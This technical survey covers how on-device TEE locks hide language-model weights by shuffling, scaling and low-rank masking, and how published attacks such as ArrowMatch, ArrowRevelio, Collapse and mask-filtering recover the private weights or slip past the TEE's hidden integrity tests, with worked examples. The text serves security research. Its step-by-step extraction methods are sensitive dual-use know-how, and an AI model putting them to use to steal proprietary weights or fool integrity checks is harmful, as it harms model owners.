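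Li and colleagues tested the lock on 20 combinations of model and task, using five language models with up to seven billion weights. Their thief copied the exposed weights into a new model and fine-tuned it on less than 1% of the training data. With plain weights, the thief's accuracy averaged 2.50 times that of a black-box baseline, in which the thief knows only the architecture. The ratio was 2.23 against ShadowNet, 1.81 against Serdab and 1.01 against TransLinkGuard.

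They also tested a thief who knows the design. This thief retrains only the second feed-forward table and the normalisation in each layer, about a third of all the weights, to try to make the model work without the TEE. For LLaMA2-7B on GSM8K (school maths problems), this attack reached 5.29%, compared with 1.04% for the black-box baseline and 42.68% for the plain model. For the smaller RoBERTa on the sentiment test SST-2, the figures were 78.12%, 75.80% and 94.03%.

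But the thief in these tests never compared the shuffled weights with a public model, although anyone can download LLaMA2-7B. In the LLaMA2-7B test, the black-box thief answered none of the medical questions correctly and seems to have started without the public weights. So the tests mainly show that shuffled weights are a bad starting point for fine-tuning.

The runtime overhead looked negligible. The TEE did 0.07% of the arithmetic for RoBERTa and 0.012% for LLaMA2-7B, compared with 3% to 38% for the older locks. Li and colleagues counted operations but did not time the system on a device.

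### Scaling instead of shuffling

Other locks scale the weights. SOTER (2022) multiplies each exposed layer by one secret number, which it changes from time to time. Each exposed layer therefore has only one unknown, and its weights stay in the right proportion to one another.

TSQP (2025) is for models whose weights are rounded to small integers. A scale turns these integers back into real numbers. For example, with a scale of 0.01, the integer 50 stands for 0.5. TSQP keeps the scale in the TEE. It also retrains the model with an extra penalty that makes its weights less similar to those of the public model it came from.

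Tempo, KV-Shield and CoreGuard are closely related. Tempo scales and shuffles the weights, KV-Shield shuffles them, and CoreGuard, also from the Zhejiang team, shuffles them with one order for all layers. All these methods are attractive because they are fast. On a desktop with an Intel SGX processor and an older graphics card, GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, took 23.3 seconds per input when run entirely in the TEE. It took 6.0 seconds with ShadowNet and 4.4 seconds with TSQP, which was only 1% slower than a system that left the weights unprotected.

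### Matching columns to a public model

These timings come from *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the USENIX Security conference. The team, from Peking University, ByteDance and the University of Illinois, reviewed eight earlier locks of this type. Seven rely on operations that treat each column of a table as a unit, mostly moving it or multiplying it by a number, neither of which changes the column's direction.

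A column with two entries can be drawn as an arrow on paper. Suppose a public model has the three columns A, B and C. The owner fine-tunes the model on private data, which changes the columns slightly, then scales and shuffles them:

| Column | Public model | After private fine-tuning | Multiplied by | Released as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 3) | (4.1, 2.9) | 0.5 | Y = (2.05, 1.45) |
| B | (0, 5) | (0.2, 5) | 3 | Z = (0.6, 15) |
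| C | (−3, 4) | (−3, 4.2) | 2 | X = (−6, 8.4) |

The thief sees X, Y and Z and doesn't know which is which. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows agree in direction, whatever their lengths. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. To calculate it, the thief multiplies the arrows entry by entry, adds the products and divides by both lengths. For X and C, the sum is 18 + 33.6 = 51.6, and the lengths are 10.32 and 5, so the similarity is almost exactly 1. The full comparison gives:

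| Released column | Public A | Public B | Public C |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Y | 1.00 | 0.58 | −0.03 |
| Z | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

The highest value in each row identifies the column. Wang and colleagues call this attack ArrowMatch. In the second step, the thief estimates each secret multiplier by comparing lengths. X is about twice as long as C, so the thief shrinks it to the length of C and gets (−2.91, 4.07), close to the true (−3, 4.2). Fine-tuning on a few labelled examples then adjusts the lengths.

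TransLinkGuard mostly shuffles rows instead of columns, but the same method works for rows.

Matching is much easier in a real model because its columns have hundreds of entries, and two unrelated columns that long are almost always nearly perpendicular. Across three models and four datasets, Wang and colleagues found that a fine-tuned column had an average similarity of 0.9994 to its public original, 0.20 to the next most similar public column, and 0.005 to a random one. Fine-tuning leaves the columns' directions almost unchanged because the private model still depends on the public model's general abilities.

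### ArrowMatch's results

Wang and colleagues attacked SOTER, TSQP, TransLinkGuard, Tempo and ShadowNet. They used BERT-Base, GPT2-Base and GPT2-XL on text, and ViT-Base, an image classifier with the transformer architecture, on pictures. The thief had less than 1% of the training data. These are some of the results against TransLinkGuard's shuffling:

| Model and task | Plain weights | Fine-tuning the shuffled weights | ArrowMatch | Black-box |
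|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, CIFAR-10 | 98.84% | 16.87% | 98.56% | 51.92% |
| ViT-Base, photographs of 101 dishes | 91.49% | 2.38% | 85.56% | 36.25% |
| BERT-Base, MNLI | 83.91% | 32.74% | 83.58% | 56.48% |
| GPT2-Base, does a text answer a question | 86.69% | 52.65% | 85.36% | 46.66% |
| GPT2-XL, SST-2 | 94.95% | 50.92% | 94.95% | 66.97% |

In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task, the copies came within five percentage points of the plain-weights result; the exception was on the photographs of dishes. Averaged over the five locks, ArrowMatch reached 1.67 times the black-box accuracy, compared with 1.70 times for plain weights. Fine-tuning the obfuscated weights without matching them first averaged 0.64 times the black-box accuracy, worse than not using them at all. The locks' designers had commonly used this cruder attack to show that their methods worked.

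The black-box baseline again looks weak, at 51.92% for CIFAR-10, but the recovered weights are strong evidence on their own. On the three smaller models, the thief put at least 99.98% of the columns back in place, and their lengths differed from the true ones by less than 2% on average. If a lock only shuffles the weights, a thief who matches every column has the exact private weights without any fine-tuning.

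TSQP's extra penalty helped little. It lowered the thief's accuracy on MNLI with GPT2-Base to 73.29%, compared with 81.15% for plain weights, but in most other cases the copy was nearly as good as the original. A stronger penalty would have reduced the model's own accuracy. ArrowMatch was almost as effective when the owner fine-tuned with LoRA.

Other groups reported similar attacks. According to *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), GroupCover (2024) had already described a similarity search that undoes such locks on the filters of image classifiers. GroupCover's own lock mixes several columns together, which hides their directions but requires much more arithmetic in the TEE. *LoRO*, by Xiong, Sun and colleagues, reported a statistical weakness in existing locks and an attack that uses prior knowledge. Xiong and Sun had also worked on TSQP.

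ArrowMatch needs a public model related to the locked one. Wang and colleagues assume the thief has the device, but the matching uses only the released weights and the downloaded public model. If the obfuscated weights are stored unencrypted, as in TransLinkGuard, a thief with only the files can do the matching too, and needs labelled examples only to adjust the lengths. A model trained from scratch may have no published relative, so Wang and colleagues accept that the simpler locks may still be viable in that case. For other models they propose ArrowCloak, a lock that also hides directions.

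### Why the masks are not fresh

The second failure, which is unrelated to the similarity between models, involves the multiplication that TransLinkGuard's overhead figures exclude. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) studied this multiplication in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*.

In LLaMA-3 8B, the second feed-forward table of each layer has 14,336 rows and 4,096 columns, and takes 224 MB in the number format that the masks require. If the TEE draws a new mask for every token, it has to load this table and multiply the mask by it to find the mask's effect, which is the work the GPU was supposed to take over.

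The fast alternative is for the TEE to draw a few random lists at the start, for example ten, and multiply each by the table once. Call the lists n₁ to n₁₀ and the table W. For each new mask, the TEE draws ten random multipliers α₁ to α₁₀ and computes

mask = α₁n₁ + … + α₁₀n₁₀

effect of the mask = α₁(n₁W) + … + α₁₀(n₁₀W).

The second line needs only the stored products, so the TEE no longer has to touch the table. Saini and colleagues, at Rutgers University, built both versions for LLaMA-3 8B on a server with Intel SGX:

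| | New random mask each time | Ten stored lists, recombined |
|---|---|---|
| TEE memory per layer | 224 MB | 0.7 MB |
| TEE arithmetic per layer and token | over 70 ms | 0.23 ms |
| Time to the first token, prompt of 128 tokens | 187 s | 3.61 s |
| Speed with eight requests at once | 0.5 tokens/s | 18.6 tokens/s |

Their program used a single processor thread, so a better program could shorten all these times. But few owners would sell a product that runs 52 times as slowly as it could. Newer server TEEs solve only the memory problem. In *SLIM*, Wang, Guan and colleagues describe the same dilemma across the field, where frequent exchanges with the TEE slow the secure schemes and the efficient schemes are insecure.

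Even the fast version is much slower than an unprotected model. Saini and colleagues report 18 tokens per second for LLaMA-3 8B with the lock and 240 without it. A TEE can make a model 13 times as slow even if it does only a hundredth of a percent of the arithmetic, because moving and masking the data also takes time.

### Filtering out the masks

Ten stored lists can't produce every possible mask. A truly random mask could be any list of 14,336 numbers, but the recombined ones all lie in a ten-dimensional part of that space. An example with lists of three numbers and two stored lists shows why this matters. After shuffling, the stored lists are (2, −1, 0) and (3, 0, −1). Every mask is a combination of them, such as (7, −2, −1) or (1, 1, −1), and every combination satisfies

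first number + 2 × second number + 3 × third number = 0.

The thief doesn't know this formula at first, but can work it out and use it:

1. The thief, who controls the GPU, hands the TEE a list of zeros instead of real data. The TEE adds a mask, shuffles the list and returns it. The result is a bare mask, say (7, −2, −1).
2. A second list of zeros gives (1, 1, −1). Two bare masks are enough to calculate the multipliers 1, 2 and 3.
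3. The thief hands over (1, 0, 0), and the TEE returns (3, −2, 1). The formula gives 3 − 4 + 3 = 2. The mask contributes zero, so the 2 must come from the 1 in the thief's list, which has moved to the second place.
4. In the same way, (0, 1, 0) gives 3 and (0, 0, 1) gives 1. The thief now knows the whole order.

For LLaMA-3 8B with ten stored lists, this takes ten queries with zeros and 14,336 with a single 1, or 14,346 in total. A thief who doesn't know how many lists the TEE has stored can find out by collecting bare masks until new ones add no dimensions. The number of dimensions is then the number of lists.

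An attacker who knows the order can recover the second feed-forward table. Repeating the procedure on the step where the TEE removes the mask gives the order of the next layer's data, which lets the attacker recover that layer's other tables, and so on through the model.

Making the TEE reject suspicious inputs, such as lists of zeros, probably wouldn't be enough to block the attack. In the example, applying the formula to the TEE's answer for any input (a, b, c) gives 2a + 3b + c. A thief who only watches ordinary inputs and answers can solve for both sets of multipliers, (1, 2, 3) for the answer and (2, 3, 1) for the input. The two sets contain the same numbers in different places, so comparing them gives the order. This would take more observations, roughly two for each position in the list, but a few conversations of ordinary length could supply them.

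### Larger models and possible repairs

Saini and colleagues measured how long it takes to recover one layer's secrets with ten stored lists:

| Model | Length of the masked list | Size of the table | Queries | Time per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 14,336 | 224 MB | 14,346 | 6.2 min |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 441 MB | 21,514 | 14.3 min |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 28,672 | 896 MB | 28,682 | 25.4 min |
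| LLaMA-3.1 405B | 53,248 | 3.25 GB | 53,258 | 100.7 min |

At these rates, the attack takes about 3.3 hours for all 32 layers of LLaMA-3 8B and about nine days for the 126 layers of the largest model. The attack program used one processor thread, and the calculations are easy to spread over many. The thief ends up with an exact copy. The reconstructed LLaMA-3 8B scored 82.34% on GSM8K, the same as the original, and ran at full speed without a TEE.

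The attack recovered nothing useful when the thief had too few bare masks to cover all the stored lists, but its success rate was 100% once the thief had enough. Saini and colleagues tried two repairs, neither of which stopped the attack. Combining a random selection of the stored lists each time increased the number of samples the thief needed, and storing more lists lengthened the attack in proportion. A TEE with 128 MB has room for at most 56 lists per layer of LLaMA-3 8B. Fully random masks would need 14,336 lists per layer, which take up about a gigabyte, more than the table itself.

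The timings of the two mask versions come from real SGX hardware. The attacks were simulated, using programs that Saini and colleagues wrote to imitate the TEE's part of the exchange, and were not run on a commercial product. The description of TransLinkGuard doesn't mention recombining stored lists, but the argument is that any such system must do something like it to be fast enough.

At least for a device in light use, the owner, or the TEE while idle, can also prepare masks in advance and use each one once. Storing the effect of one mask takes 16 kilobytes in LLaMA-3 8B, and the mask itself can be regenerated from a short random number. Over 32 layers, 1,000 tokens would use up about half a gigabyte of stored effects. This attack would not work against such masks, but preparing them takes as much arithmetic as the slow version, just at a different time.

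This attack requires the device itself, not just a copy of the files, because every equation depends on an output from the TEE. It doesn't require a public relative of the model, so it also works on models trained from scratch, where ArrowMatch fails. It needs no training data either, because the thief solves for the order exactly instead of fine-tuning a copy.

### Finding the hidden tests

SOTER and TSQP have a similar weakness in how they catch a dishonest GPU. The TEE mixes test lists with the real data. It already knows the right answers to these tests, and it stops the session if the GPU gets one wrong. To save time, it makes each test by recombining ten stored lists whose right answers it has also stored.

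All the tests therefore lie in the same ten-dimensional space, while the real data keeps changing. In the attack by Saini and colleagues, the thief records two separate groups of exchanges, each slightly larger than the number of stored lists. Each group contains enough tests to span that space, and the two groups have only the tests in common, so the thief can calculate the overlap by solving a set of linear equations. The thief then answers any list inside the overlap correctly, because it is a test, and can return whatever is useful for any list outside it, which is real data.

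This worked every time in the simulation once the thief had enough samples, but Saini and colleagues used random numbers from a bell curve in place of a real model's data. Real data has more structure, and if two groups of exchanges shared some of it, the overlap would also contain genuine lists, so the thief would need more varied inputs. A device owner who can recognise the tests can feed the TEE false results without detection. A lock that relies on these tests to keep its user honest then has to withstand chosen inputs like the lists of zeros.

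## 2025 to late 2026: masks that hide the direction of each weight column

ArrowMatch works because scaling and shuffling leave the direction of every weight column unchanged. Wang, Dong and colleagues, who devised it, proposed a defence called ArrowCloak in the same 2025 paper. ArrowCloak adds a secret vector to each column before the shuffle, which changes the column's direction. In their tests, this reduced ArrowMatch's performance to roughly the black-box baseline. In August and September 2026, two other groups published attacks that still recover the weights, and one of the attacks needs neither the device nor any labelled data.

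### One secret vector for a whole table

The TEE draws a small whole number for each column of the private table, multiplies every column by its number and adds up the results. The sum is a single vector, v. For each column w, the TEE then picks a positive scale p and a multiplier q, and computes

p × w + q × v.

It shuffles these new columns and releases them to the GPU. In an invented table with three columns, suppose all the whole numbers are 1, so v is A + B + C = (6, 6, 6):

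| Column | Public relative | After private fine-tuning | p | q | Released as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3.1, 2, 0.9) | (3, 2, 1) | 2 | 1 | (12, 10, 8) |
| B | (0.1, 3.9, −1) | (0, 4, −1) | 1 | 2 | (12, 16, 11) |
| C | (2.9, 0.1, 6) | (3, 0, 6) | 1 | 3 | (21, 18, 24) |

A thief who compares directions now mistakes B and C for A. All three released columns lean towards v, and A is the public column closest to v in direction. The released version of B has a cosine similarity of 0.91 with public A and 0.57 with public B. The released version of C also matches public A best, by 0.88 to 0.85.

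The TEE can undo the mask with very little work. For the input (1, 2, 3), the correct outputs are 10, 5 and 21, and the GPU returns 56, 77 and 129. The TEE multiplies the input by v itself, which gives 36, and then corrects each output:

- (56 − 1 × 36) / 2 = 10
- (77 − 2 × 36) / 1 = 5
- (129 − 3 × 36) / 1 = 21

However many columns the table has, the TEE does one multiplication by a vector, plus a subtraction and a division per column. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, calculate that for BERT-base this correction takes 0.20% of the arithmetic of the protected multiplications. They write the released table as

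(W D + v qᵀ) Π,

where W is the private table, D holds the scales, q lists the multipliers and Π is the shuffle.

As with the shuffling locks, the delay is longer than the arithmetic alone would account for. Mao and colleagues report that ArrowCloak's delay is about 1.5 times that of TSQP, the lock that only scales. In a prototype built by Zhou and colleagues at Tsinghua, one block of BERT-base took 923 milliseconds under ArrowCloak, and the GPU was working for only 6 of them. Most of the rest went to moving data and to the TEE's corrections. The prototype ran Python inside the TEE and passed data through network sockets, so a carefully engineered product would be faster.

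### The appeal to Learning with Errors

Wang and colleagues also argued that recovering the weights would require solving Learning with Errors (LWE), a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Many modern encryption schemes rely on LWE being hard to solve.

In an LWE puzzle, the secret is a list of whole numbers, say (3, 5), and sums wrap around a circle of, say, 17 positions. The puzzle shows a random row, such as (4, 7). The row's product with the secret is 4×3 + 7×5 = 47, which is 13 on the circle because 47 = 2×17 + 13. The puzzle adds a small random error and shows 14. If the answers were exact, ordinary algebra could recover the secret from a few rows. If there were errors but no circle, least squares, the standard method for fitting noisy equations, would usually find it. Nobody knows an efficient method when the puzzle has both errors and a circle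 and the lists contain several hundred numbers.

ArrowCloak's designers noticed that

public table = released table × inverse of the secret operation + (public table − private table)

has the same outline. The released table plays the part of the random rows, the inverse operation is the secret, and the changes made by fine-tuning are the errors. Liu and colleagues, most of them at the University of Southern California, examined this argument in August 2026 and found three faults.

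The argument that ArrowCloak is as hard to break as LWE runs in the wrong direction. The designers would need to show that anyone who can break ArrowCloak could also solve LWE puzzles. They showed that an ArrowCloak table can be written as an LWE puzzle, which proves much less, because some LWE puzzles are easy. For example, a system of exact equations is an easy LWE puzzle in which all the errors are zero.

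*Converting the weights to whole numbers breaks the equation.* LWE uses whole numbers and weights are fractions, so the designers multiply every table by a large number and round. If that number is 16, the product 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 should become 4, but each factor becomes 8, and their product is 64. Modular arithmetic does not remove the extra factor of 16. A correct conversion would have to divide it out and track the rounding errors, and the published one does neither.

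LWE requires rows drawn uniformly at random and errors drawn independently of them, but ArrowCloak takes both from the same private weights. Its designers had checked only that the fine-tuning changes, taken by themselves, look like a bell curve with enough spread.

Liu and colleagues repeated that check on real models. The changes passed the bell-curve test in all 73 protected layers of a BERT model and in 39 of 48 layers of GPT-2, but in only one of 48 layers of an image classifier and in none of the 128 layers of two image generators. They also built an artificial private model whose changes were bell-curve noise. Their attack still put 99.9% of its columns back in order, so passing the check gives no protection.

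Chiang, Zingg and colleagues had objected to the LWE argument a few weeks earlier, in an appendix to their July 2026 paper on a masking system called MOSAIC. According to Liu and colleagues, the objection is that someone can tell real fine-tuning changes from independent random noise by looking at the outputs. The appendix did not include an attack. A scheme could still be secure even if its proof failed, so the practical question was whether anyone could recover the weights.

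### Finding the vector and removing it

Liu and colleagues' attack, ArrowRevelio, starts from the fact that every released column contains a multiple of the same v. It takes four steps:

1. The thief subtracts the average column from every released column. What remains spreads out much further along v than in any other direction, because all the masks lie on that one line. Singular value decomposition, which SLIP also uses, returns the line as the table's strongest component.
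2. The thief removes from every column, released and public, whatever part of it lies along that line. In the example, v has equal entries, so this means subtracting from each entry the average of its column. The released (12, 16, 11) becomes (−1, 3, −2), and public B becomes (−0.9, 2.9, −2).
3. The thief compares directions again, as in ArrowMatch, and chooses the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.
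4. For each pair, the thief finds the scale and the multiple of v that bring the public column closest to the released one, subtracts that multiple and divides by the scale.

After step 2, the similarities in the example single out the right partners:

| Released column | Public A | Public B | Public C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 10, 8) | 1.00 | 0.21 | −0.53 |
| (12, 16, 11) | 0.19 | 1.00 | −0.93 |
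| (21, 18, 24) | −0.50 | −0.95 | 1.00 |

For the middle column, step 4 gives (0.03, 3.92, −0.94), while the private column is (0, 4, −1). The copy keeps the private changes in every direction except v. Along v, the thief cannot tell the owner's changes from the mask, so the copy has the public relative's value.

Three columns are too few for step 1, but real tables have hundreds. The strength of the mask's component is

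λ = (sum of the squared multipliers, after subtracting their average) × (squared length of v).

Both factors grow with the number of columns, so under mild conditions λ grows at least with its square, while the disturbance δ from the ordinary weights grows more slowly. Liu and colleagues prove that the angle θ between the estimated line and the true one satisfies sin²θ ≤ 2δ/λ. Adding columns therefore makes the vector easier to find, and the lock gets weaker as models grow. In the worst layer they measured, δ/λ was 0.00059, which guarantees an error below two degrees. The largest actual error was 0.032 degrees.

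They ran the attack on six combinations of model and task and recovered between 99.92% and 100% of the column order. These are the results for the three classifiers:

| Model and task | Private model's accuracy | Recovered copy's accuracy | Same answer from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100 | 92.37% | 90.78% | 94.39% |
| BERT-base, SST-2 | 91.63% | 91.86% | 99.54% |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | 90.83% | 91.06% | 97.94% |

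A fourth model, which outlines growths in medical images, agreed with its copy on 98.35% of the output. The evidence for the two image generators is weaker. Their copies drew recognisably the same emoji as the originals but with different accessories and backgrounds, and there was no accuracy figure to compare.

On BERT-base, the attack took 11.5 seconds. It needs only the released weights and the related public model, without queries to the device or labelled examples. Liu and colleagues describe their attacker as the device's owner, but someone who copied one set of obfuscated weights from the device's memory could also run the attack.

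### Using more than one vector

An owner might respond by adding a different mix of several secret vectors to each column. This addition is called a low-rank mask, and its rank r is the number of independent vectors in the mix. ArrowCloak's mask has rank 1. *LoRO*, the 2025 lock by Xiong, Sun and colleagues, uses a low-rank mask as its only protection and changes it between uses. The TEE undoes a mask of rank r by multiplying the input by r vectors instead of one.

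Liu and colleagues raised the rank on BERT-base, whose columns have 768 entries, and repeated the whole attack:

| Rank of the mask | Column order recovered | Copy gives the private model's answer | TEE arithmetic, compared with doing all protected multiplications itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
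| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

The thief can work out the rank from the strengths of the components, which drop abruptly where the mask ends. This drop gave the right rank in every protected layer.

Higher ranks still leave the order exposed, but they make the copy worse because the thief has to fill in more directions with public values. At rank 512, the copy agrees with the private model no more often than chance on a test with two possible answers. But at that rank the TEE does as much arithmetic as it would without a GPU, which defeats the purpose of the lock.

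The agreement figures also make the defence look stronger than it is, since this thief never fine-tunes. A copy at rank 256 has the right order and the true private weights in two thirds of all directions. That is a far better starting point for training than the public relative, and a thief with a few hundred labelled examples would use it.

### Four building blocks

The Tsinghua group took a more general approach in September 2026. Zhou and colleagues observed that most locks of this kind combine four operations, all cheap for a TEE to undo:

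- A sparse mask S changes a small fraction of the weights. The TEE corrects only those entries.
- A low-rank mask L adds combinations of a few secret vectors.
- Scaling D multiplies each column by its own number.
- Shuffling Π changes the order of the columns.

Any combination of the four, in any order and however often repeated, reduces to the form

(W + S + L) D Π.

The proof simplifies combinations of the masking operations. Two shuffles in a row equal one shuffle, and two scalings equal one scaling. Shuffling and then scaling gives the same result as scaling with the scale factors rearranged and then shuffling. The sum of two sparse masks is still sparse, and the rank of the sum of two low-rank masks is at most the sum of their ranks. Adding more of these operations therefore produces nothing new, as long as the TEE's work stays small.

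Zhou and colleagues fitted seven published locks into this form, and built an attack on the form itself, called Collapse. They ran it on five of the locks and on all four operations together:

| Lock | Operations | Do the secrets change between uses? | Average accuracy of the thief's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | S | No | 90.54% |
| Magnitude | S | No | not tested |
| LoRO | L | Yes | 90.63% |
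| TransLinkGuard | Π | No | 90.59% |
| SOTER | D | Yes | not tested |
| TSQP | D | No | 90.53% |
| ArrowCloak | L, D, Π | Yes | 90.33% |
| All four together | S, L, D, Π | All but S | 89.97% |

The averages cover the same ten combinations as the two baselines (91.11% white-box and 62.51% black-box), so the locks lowered the thief's average result by about one point. No copy was more than three points below the white-box result for its model and task. Fine-tuning the obfuscated weights without first recovering anything gave about 40%.

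Two locks, ShadowNet and GroupCover, do not fit the form. An earlier attack had already broken ShadowNet. GroupCover selects which columns to mix by how close they are to one another, and a thief can estimate those distances from the related public model.

### Comparing several versions of the same weights

Several of these locks change their secrets every few rounds to limit how much a thief sees of any one mask. Collapse compares the masked versions that a thief collects as a result, which differ in their vectors, scales and order.

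The attack begins by lining up the columns of two versions, using only counting. Suppose the mask has rank 2. The thief takes 80 columns from each version and counts how many of the 160 are independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. If both sets come from the same 80 private columns, those contribute 80 independent directions and the two masks add two each, so the count is 84. If only 79 of the private columns match, the count is 85.

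Two random sets of 80 columns, drawn from 768, share about eight. The thief swaps one column at a time, keeping each swap that increases the overlap, until the count reaches 84. The thief then drops one column from each side and counts again to find which columns match, and adds one column to each side to extend the pairing to the rest of the table.

With four versions lined up, the thief can remove the masks completely:

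1. Two separate groups of columns, both taken from the same two versions, have only the mask directions in common. Finding that overlap gives the directions of both masks.
2. Outside those directions, the columns are free of the mask.
3. The other two versions have masks in other directions, so they show the part of each column that the first two hide.

This avoids the guesswork in ArrowRevelio, which uses only one version and has to guess the part of each weight column that lies along the mask. Zhou and colleagues conclude that changing the key more often can make theft easier.

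This leaves the private table with its sparse mask, its columns in unknown order and scale. Collapse matches the columns by direction to those of the related public model, treats the entries that differ most as the sparse mask, replaces them with public values, and fine-tunes. In three runs on BERT-base, the attack put every column in the right place and located 99.2% of the sparse entries.

The thief needs the related public model, labelled data equal to at most 1% of the training set, and, when the lock uses a low-rank mask, at least four differently masked versions. The thief gets these versions by watching the device over several refreshes, so copying a file once is not enough. The largest model tested was Qwen2.5-1.5B. Zhou and colleagues also outline an attack on locks whose sparse mask changes too, but report no measurements for it.

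The counting tests used small ranks. As described, the mask-removal step requires six times the rank to fit within BERT-base's 768 directions, so it can handle ranks up to 128. A thief facing a higher-rank mask could use ArrowRevelio to get the column order, which it recovered at every rank tested, and then compare versions as Collapse does. Neither paper tests this combination, but it makes a moderately higher rank look like a poor defence for any lock that refreshes its secrets.

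### Mixing columns in pairs

All four operations keep the columns separate, in the sense that every released column still descends from one private column. Zhou and colleagues propose to change that by releasing blends. For two private columns a and b, the TEE might release a + 3b and 2a + 7b. If the correct outputs are 10 and 5, the GPU returns 25 and 55, and the TEE recovers the originals as 7×25 − 3×55 = 10 and −2×25 + 55 = 5. The lock mixes the rows in pairs as well, and the TEE applies the matching change to the input. The extended form is

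M₁⁻¹ (W + L + S) M₂,

where M₁ and M₂ do the mixing and M₁⁻¹ is the reverse of M₁. In the prototype, a block of BERT-base took 903 milliseconds, about the same as with ArrowCloak.

Against this lock, Collapse averaged 62.23% over nine combinations of model and task, which is the black-box level, but the results varied widely. On SST-2 with Qwen2.5-0.5B, the copy was 1.31 times as accurate as the black-box baseline, so the obfuscated weights may still have helped there. For the image classifier, the copy was only 0.78 times as accurate as the baseline, and a real thief would have discarded it and used the public model.

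Zhou and colleagues ran Collapse without adapting it to the new lock, and they claim no general security. Their caution is warranted, since ArrowMatch also dropped to the black-box level against ArrowCloak before somebody wrote an attack for ArrowCloak. For a table of 768 by 768 weights, the two mixing operations together contain about 3,000 non-zero numbers, while the released table has 589,824 entries whose originals the thief knows approximately from the public relative. Those entries contain plenty of information to determine the mixing, but extracting it is harder because the thief must also find out which columns and rows were mixed together.

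### Dense masks and where their cost goes

Amulet, which Mao and colleagues at Wuhan University and two partner institutions described in December 2025, mixes every column and every row with all the others. For each table W, the TEE draws two full tables of random numbers, Q and Q′, and releases

Q⁻¹ W Q′.

Nothing in this has to be cheap to undo, because the TEE does not undo it layer by layer. It masks the input once with Q and with another random table P. The GPU computes

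(P X Q)(Q⁻¹ W Q′) = P X W Q′,

and the next table starts with the reverse of Q′, so the masks cancel all the way through the network. The TEE steps in twice, to mask the input and to unmask the answer.

ReLU and similar functions act on each number separately, so they give wrong results on mixed data. Before each function, the GPU multiplies the data by prepared tables that replace the mixing with a shuffle, hidden among extra numbers. It then applies the function and restores the mixing. This takes four additional large multiplications per function, along with stored tables, so the overhead moves from the TEE to the GPU. On a laptop, Amulet took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as the unprotected model, and was eight to nine times as fast as running everything in the TEE. The classifier ResNet-152 grew from 223 to 677 megabytes.

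Mao and colleagues give a proof that the released tables contain no information whatever about the weights. The proof considers one table at a time and assumes independent masks on its two sides. In the actual design, neighbouring tables share masks. In an attention layer, the released value table ends with a mask S, and the output table that follows begins with its reverse. A thief can multiply the two, S disappears, and the result is

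N⁻¹ (value table × output table) N,

with the same secret N on both sides. Some properties of a table survive such an operation. If the original product had the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), a suitable N would turn it into (−2, −4) and (3, 7). The numbers on the diagonal change from 1 and 4 to −2 and 7, and both pairs add up to 5.

Taken together, the tables reveal some information, but it is unclear whether it is enough to recover the weights. A thief who has the public relative knows the original product approximately and the masked one exactly, and could try to solve for N, since every layer supplies as many equations as N has entries. Mao and colleagues support their proof by comparing the statistics of masked and original weights. This comparison would not detect a relation between two tables, and they did not run a recovery attack.

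MOSAIC, from Chiang and colleagues, targets cloud servers, where the trusted part can itself be a powerful GPU. The only measurements here come from the paper on a competing system, *Maverick* (2026), which ran MOSAIC's code on a model with 72 billion weights. The masked weights took up about 290 gigabytes, twice the usual two bytes per weight, and needed three untrusted GPUs beside the trusted one. The untrusted side spent 479 milliseconds on each generated token, which limits an answer to about two tokens per second. *Maverick* needed 22 milliseconds on one untrusted GPU, but that time leaves out preparing its masks, which MOSAIC's time includes, and the two systems give different guarantees.

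### Why cheap masks leak

A mask made of independent random numbers, one for each weight, would hide a table perfectly. A 768 by 768 table would need 589,824 secret numbers. To correct the GPU's output, the TEE would have to multiply the input by all of them, which is the work the GPU was supposed to do for it. Zhou and colleagues use this case to explain why every practical lock has a mask with some regularity. ArrowCloak's secrets for the same table come to about 2,300 numbers and an ordering. The regularity reduces the computation needed for the correction, but it also creates a pattern across hundreds of columns that linear algebra is good at finding.

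In the table of ranks, each added vector hides one more direction but requires one more multiplication in the TEE. This tradeoff is an observation about the masks tried so far, and nobody has proved that a safe mask that needs little TEE computation cannot exist. It also applies only to weights that the GPU has to multiply with. A short key can make a stored file unrecoverable without the key, but the GPU can't compute with the scrambled file.

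Most of these attacks also rely on the public relative. Liu and colleagues tested this by giving ArrowRevelio the wrong one, an independently trained GPT-2 with the same architecture. The attack recovered 0.09% of the order, and the copy scored 51.83% on SST-2, about the same as guessing. The average gap between the best and second-best match was 0.009, compared with 0.805 for the correct relative, so a thief can tell when a candidate is wrong.

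That attack was given bad information, though, and a thief with no related model would try another method. The released weights are enough to find the mask's direction. In Collapse, lining up the versions and removing the low-rank masks doesn't require a public model either. The thief then has the private columns, but not their scale or order, so the model doesn't work yet. There may be no way to get further with the files alone. A thief with the device can try to learn the order from the TEE's outputs, as Saini and colleagues did with the shuffling locks.

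## 2024 to 2026: encrypted weights and whole models in trusted hardware

Scrambling locks are needed because a GPU has to multiply with the weights where the thief can observe it. An owner who only needs to protect the stored file can encrypt it with a standard cipher such as AES. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and a thief who tested a billion billion per second would need more than 10⁵¹ years to try them all. Fine-tuning the encrypted weights doesn't help either, as with Deep-Lock, so the thief does no better than the black-box baseline.

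An encrypted model can't run until some machine has the key, so the owner has to decide which machines to trust with the key and what happens to the weights after decryption.

### An encrypted file format

Safetensors is a popular file format for language models. Each file begins with a header that lists the name, shape and position of every table of weights, and the numbers follow. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CryptoTensors*, extended the format to hold encrypted weights. The header stays readable, so existing software can still find its way around the file. The program that saves a model works as follows:

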